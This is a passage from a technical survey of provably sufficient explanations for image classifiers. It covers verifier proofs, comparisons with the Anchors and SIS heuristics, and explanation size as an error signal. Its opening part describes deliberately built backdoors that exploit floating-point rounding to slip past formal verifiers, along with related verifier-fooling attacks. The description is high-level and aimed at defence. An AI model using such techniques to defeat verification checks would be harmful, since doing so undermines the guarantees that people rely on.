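The eight verifiers include β-CROWN and DeepPoly, but not Marabou or CORA, which several of the explanation methods use. Szász and colleagues say every verifier they know of has the same weakness. The Order 3 result is less alarming in practice, because none of the eight combinations of hardware, software and batch size they tried activated that backdoor.

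They also discuss two related attacks from 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation solver, so verifiers that only propagate bounds weren't affected. Jia and Rinard's attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would stop Zombori and colleagues' attack by making the proof correct, but it wouldn't stop the new backdoors, which exploit the difference between the exact network and the one that runs.

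How much this matters depends on who made the network, because the backdoors are built deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding probably changes the scores very little. But a search for a minimal explanation keeps freeing features until little of the margin is left. In the earlier 784-pixel example, the margin starts at 10 and ends with a guaranteed minimum of only 0.02. It therefore makes sense to ask for the guaranteed margin too, and to compare it with how much the scores differ between repeated runs on the actual hardware.

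For a network from an untrusted source, the verifier has to model the hardware. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are safe if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the deployed network, and that order never varies. On parallel hardware, the order often varies. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, is another possibility because its rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves the problem.

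### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs, so some write out a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. One version of Marabou writes this proof as a tree. Each fork splits the problem into two cases, and each branch must end with a proof that its case contains no counterexample.

In the modified small network, the proof that {x2, x3} is sufficient at (1,1,1) needs one case split, the earlier one on whether 2x1 − 1 is negative. The checker only has to confirm that the margin is 0.25 in both cases and that together they cover every x1, regardless of how the verifier chose the split.

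Larger proofs take a lot of computing resources. Elboher, Isac and colleagues point out that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, that storing the proof takes a lot of memory, and that the verifier has to turn off some of its optimisations while recording it.

Their two-part proof through an abstract network is meant to reduce this work. For the earlier check that freed x3 in the small network, with all the hidden neurons merged, one part would confirm the three neurons' intervals. The other would confirm that A's lowest score in the merged network is above B's highest.

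In the proposed procedure, any fast verifier can search for a merged network that is precise enough, and a proof-producing verifier runs only after that search succeeds. If the second verifier can't produce a proof, the procedure restores some neurons and tries again. The design uses CORA to merge neurons and Marabou to write the proof. CORA's merged networks have intervals as biases, so the procedure must first translate them into a form that Marabou accepts.

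An explanation needs only one such proof, for the final set. But the most features vary in that check, so the merged network may have to keep most of its neurons and the proof may not be much shorter. The proof also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so even a perfect checker wouldn't detect the backdoors described above.

### What the proof adds over heuristics

Bassan and colleagues compared their method with Anchors and SIS, two methods that use samples to look for a sufficient set. The table gives the share of sets that were sufficient and the average time per image, over 100 images per dataset.

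| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Merging with refinement | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

The provable method reaches 100% because it returns only sets that have passed the verifier. Heuristics aren't always faster, since SIS took more than twice as long as the provable method on MNIST. If the other methods were tested with CORA alone, their true shares of sufficient sets could be somewhat higher, because CORA can fail to certify a set that is sufficient.

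Anchors and SIS weren't designed for worst-case changes, so a set can fail this test and still meet its method's own standard. The exceptions might also be rare. Wu, Wu and Barrett tested explanations from Anchors with 1,000 changes per image, and only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations held under all of them. If each change had the same independent chance of altering the class, a chance of 0.1% would leave about 37% of explanations intact, and a chance of 0.2% would leave about 14%. Both chances are far below the 5% of exceptions that Anchors allows.

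So the heuristic sets may be robust to random noise. The proof matters when even rare exceptions are unacceptable, or when someone may be looking for them.

The proof guarantees nothing outside the radius. Wang and colleagues replaced the features outside each explanation with features from images of a rival class, and measured how often the prediction did not switch to that class. VeriX scored 99% on MNIST and 93% on traffic signs, compared with 94% and 56% for an adapted version of Anchors. The replacements can change features by much more than ε, so a score below 100% doesn't contradict VeriX's guarantee.

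These scores aren't a fair comparison, though, because VeriX kept 472 features fixed on MNIST and 765 on traffic signs, while Anchors kept 42 and 75. Keeping most of an image fixed makes the prediction hard to change, whichever method chose the pixels. A method that only compares the image with a similar one from the dataset kept 783 features on traffic signs and scored 100% without any proof.

### Where the highlighted pixels fall

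People naturally judge an explanation by whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object. In one example, VeriX explained the classification of a photograph of a 30 mph sign with 276 pixels, largely scattered over the background, while VeriX+ used 117, mostly around the number 30. Wu and colleagues say the VeriX+ explanation makes more sense.

But both sets of pixels are sufficient for the same decision by the same network, so the scattered pixels can't be evidence that the network relies on the background if the central ones are evidence that it doesn't. The sets differ because the two searches attempted to free the pixels in different orders. The share of highlighted pixels that fall on a sign therefore depends on both the network and the heuristic used to rank the pixels, which the proof doesn't certify.

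The same caution applies to the targeted explanations from ViTaX. For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" as the rival, Wang and colleagues found that the highlighted pixels lay along one side of the arrow's shaft, where the head of a right-turn arrow would appear. A gradient ranking chose these convincing-looking pixels, and the verifier proved only that they could all vary by ε without the rival overtaking the predicted class.

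### What the proof leaves open

A proof of sufficiency doesn't identify the cause of a decision. In the original small network, the decision depends entirely on x2, but with a radius of 0.5 the explanation at (1,1,1) is empty because every permitted change is too small to alter the decision. A feature may also be in the explanation only because of a counterexample whose values never occur together in practice.

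An explanation can look sensible even when the network reasons badly. Suppose a network recognises stop signs by the rule "x1 or (x2 and x3)", where x1 is a sticker that happened to appear in the training photographs, x2 is the sign's shape and x3 is its lettering. For a photograph with all three, a search that frees x1 first returns {shape, lettering}. This explanation is sufficient and minimal, but it does not show that the network would call anything with the sticker a stop sign.

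A single explanation is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, but an auditor who suspects the sticker can check with one verifier query whether {sticker} is sufficient. The auditor can also rerun the search and test the sticker last. For this network, that search would return {sticker}.

A proof can't establish whether these explanations help people understand a network. Bassan and colleagues judge explanations by their size and computation time. Wu and colleagues leave the study of whether explanations are useful to humans for future work, and Wang and colleagues say that user studies with domain experts are still needed to find out whether targeted explanations help in practice. These experiments therefore don't yet support the claim that provable explanations improve human understanding.

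A useful study could show people an explanation and ask them which changes to the image might alter the prediction. Some would probably assume that the pixels outside the explanation never matter, but the guarantee covers only changes of up to ε to those pixels while the highlighted pixels stay fixed. This misreading could make people overconfident.

### Is a smaller explanation better?

Bassan and colleagues describe the preference for small explanations as a common assumption in the literature. The preference is reasonable when two sets explain the same decision with the same guarantee, since the smaller one leaves more features free. But size is a poor basis for comparing explanations with different guarantees. For example, reducing ε makes an explanation smaller only because the explanation has to hold against smaller changes to the input.

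Differences in explanation size between networks are also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained one MNIST network normally and another to resist attacks. For correctly classified images, explanations averaged 177 pixels for the normal network and 128 for the resistant one. The researchers suggest that the resistant network had learned which pixels contain the key information.

A simpler possible reason is that more pixels can be free at once if each one lowers the margin less. This fits the rise in the share of correctly classified images with an empty explanation, from 4% to 52%. The averages leave those images out. If we count them as zero pixels, the averages become about 170 and 61. The smaller explanations reflect greater robustness, but they don't show that the network's decisions are easier to understand.

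With ViTaX, preferring smaller sets can favor a weaker verifier. Wang and colleagues count a smaller set as better, although the features in the set are the ones that may vary. On a small MNIST network, an exact solver certified about 130 pixels and a faster approximate one certified 111. The approximate solver's set is probably smaller because that solver could prove less, since the search goes through the same ranking with both. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the approximation may lead the search to a more critical set.

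Among explanations with the same guarantee, a larger set of pixels can be clearer than the smallest one. A connected stroke of sixty pixels may be easier to interpret than thirty isolated ones. The larger set is still sufficient if it contains the smaller one.

### Explanation size as a warning sign

An unusually large explanation may be a useful warning that the prediction is wrong. Wu and colleagues found that explanations for the normally trained MNIST network averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. A likely reason is that wrong predictions tend to have small margins, so fewer pixels can be free. In the earlier 784-pixel example with a radius of 0.02, reducing the margin from 10 to 4 increases the explanation from 285 pixels to 585.

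To test the idea, they collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions for each of MNIST and GTSRB. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on 700 predictions to recognise errors from the explanation size and the network's confidence, then tested it on the other 300. It was right 82% of the time on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, compared with about 50% for guessing. Explanation size alone did about as well as confidence alone.

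Half of the predictions in this test were wrong, far more than in normal use. The fully connected MNIST network in the same paper misclassifies about 6% of images. Suppose the detector flags 82% of errors and 18% of correct predictions. Among 1,000 images, it would flag about 51 of the 62 errors and 169 of the 938 correct predictions, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms.

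Explanation size did better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier cropped, greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They measured detection by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random photograph has a larger explanation than a random digit. The AUROC was 93% for CIFAR-10 and 98% for GTSRB, higher than confidence achieved on either. However, this is a fairly easy test because photographs look very different from handwritten digits, and handwritten letters would be a harder one.

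Explanations are also slow to compute. VeriX+ took about 42 seconds per image on the convolutional MNIST network, while the confidence comes with the prediction. If explanation size mainly reflects how much change the margin allows before the prediction flips, a single bound on the margin might give much the same warning in a fraction of the time. Comparing the bound with explanation size would show whether the full explanation is worth computing for this purpose.

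Anyone who uses explanation size as a warning has to set the threshold separately for each network, radius, search order and verifier. A weaker verifier leaves more pixels in the explanation, so a threshold set with a stronger one would flag ordinary predictions.
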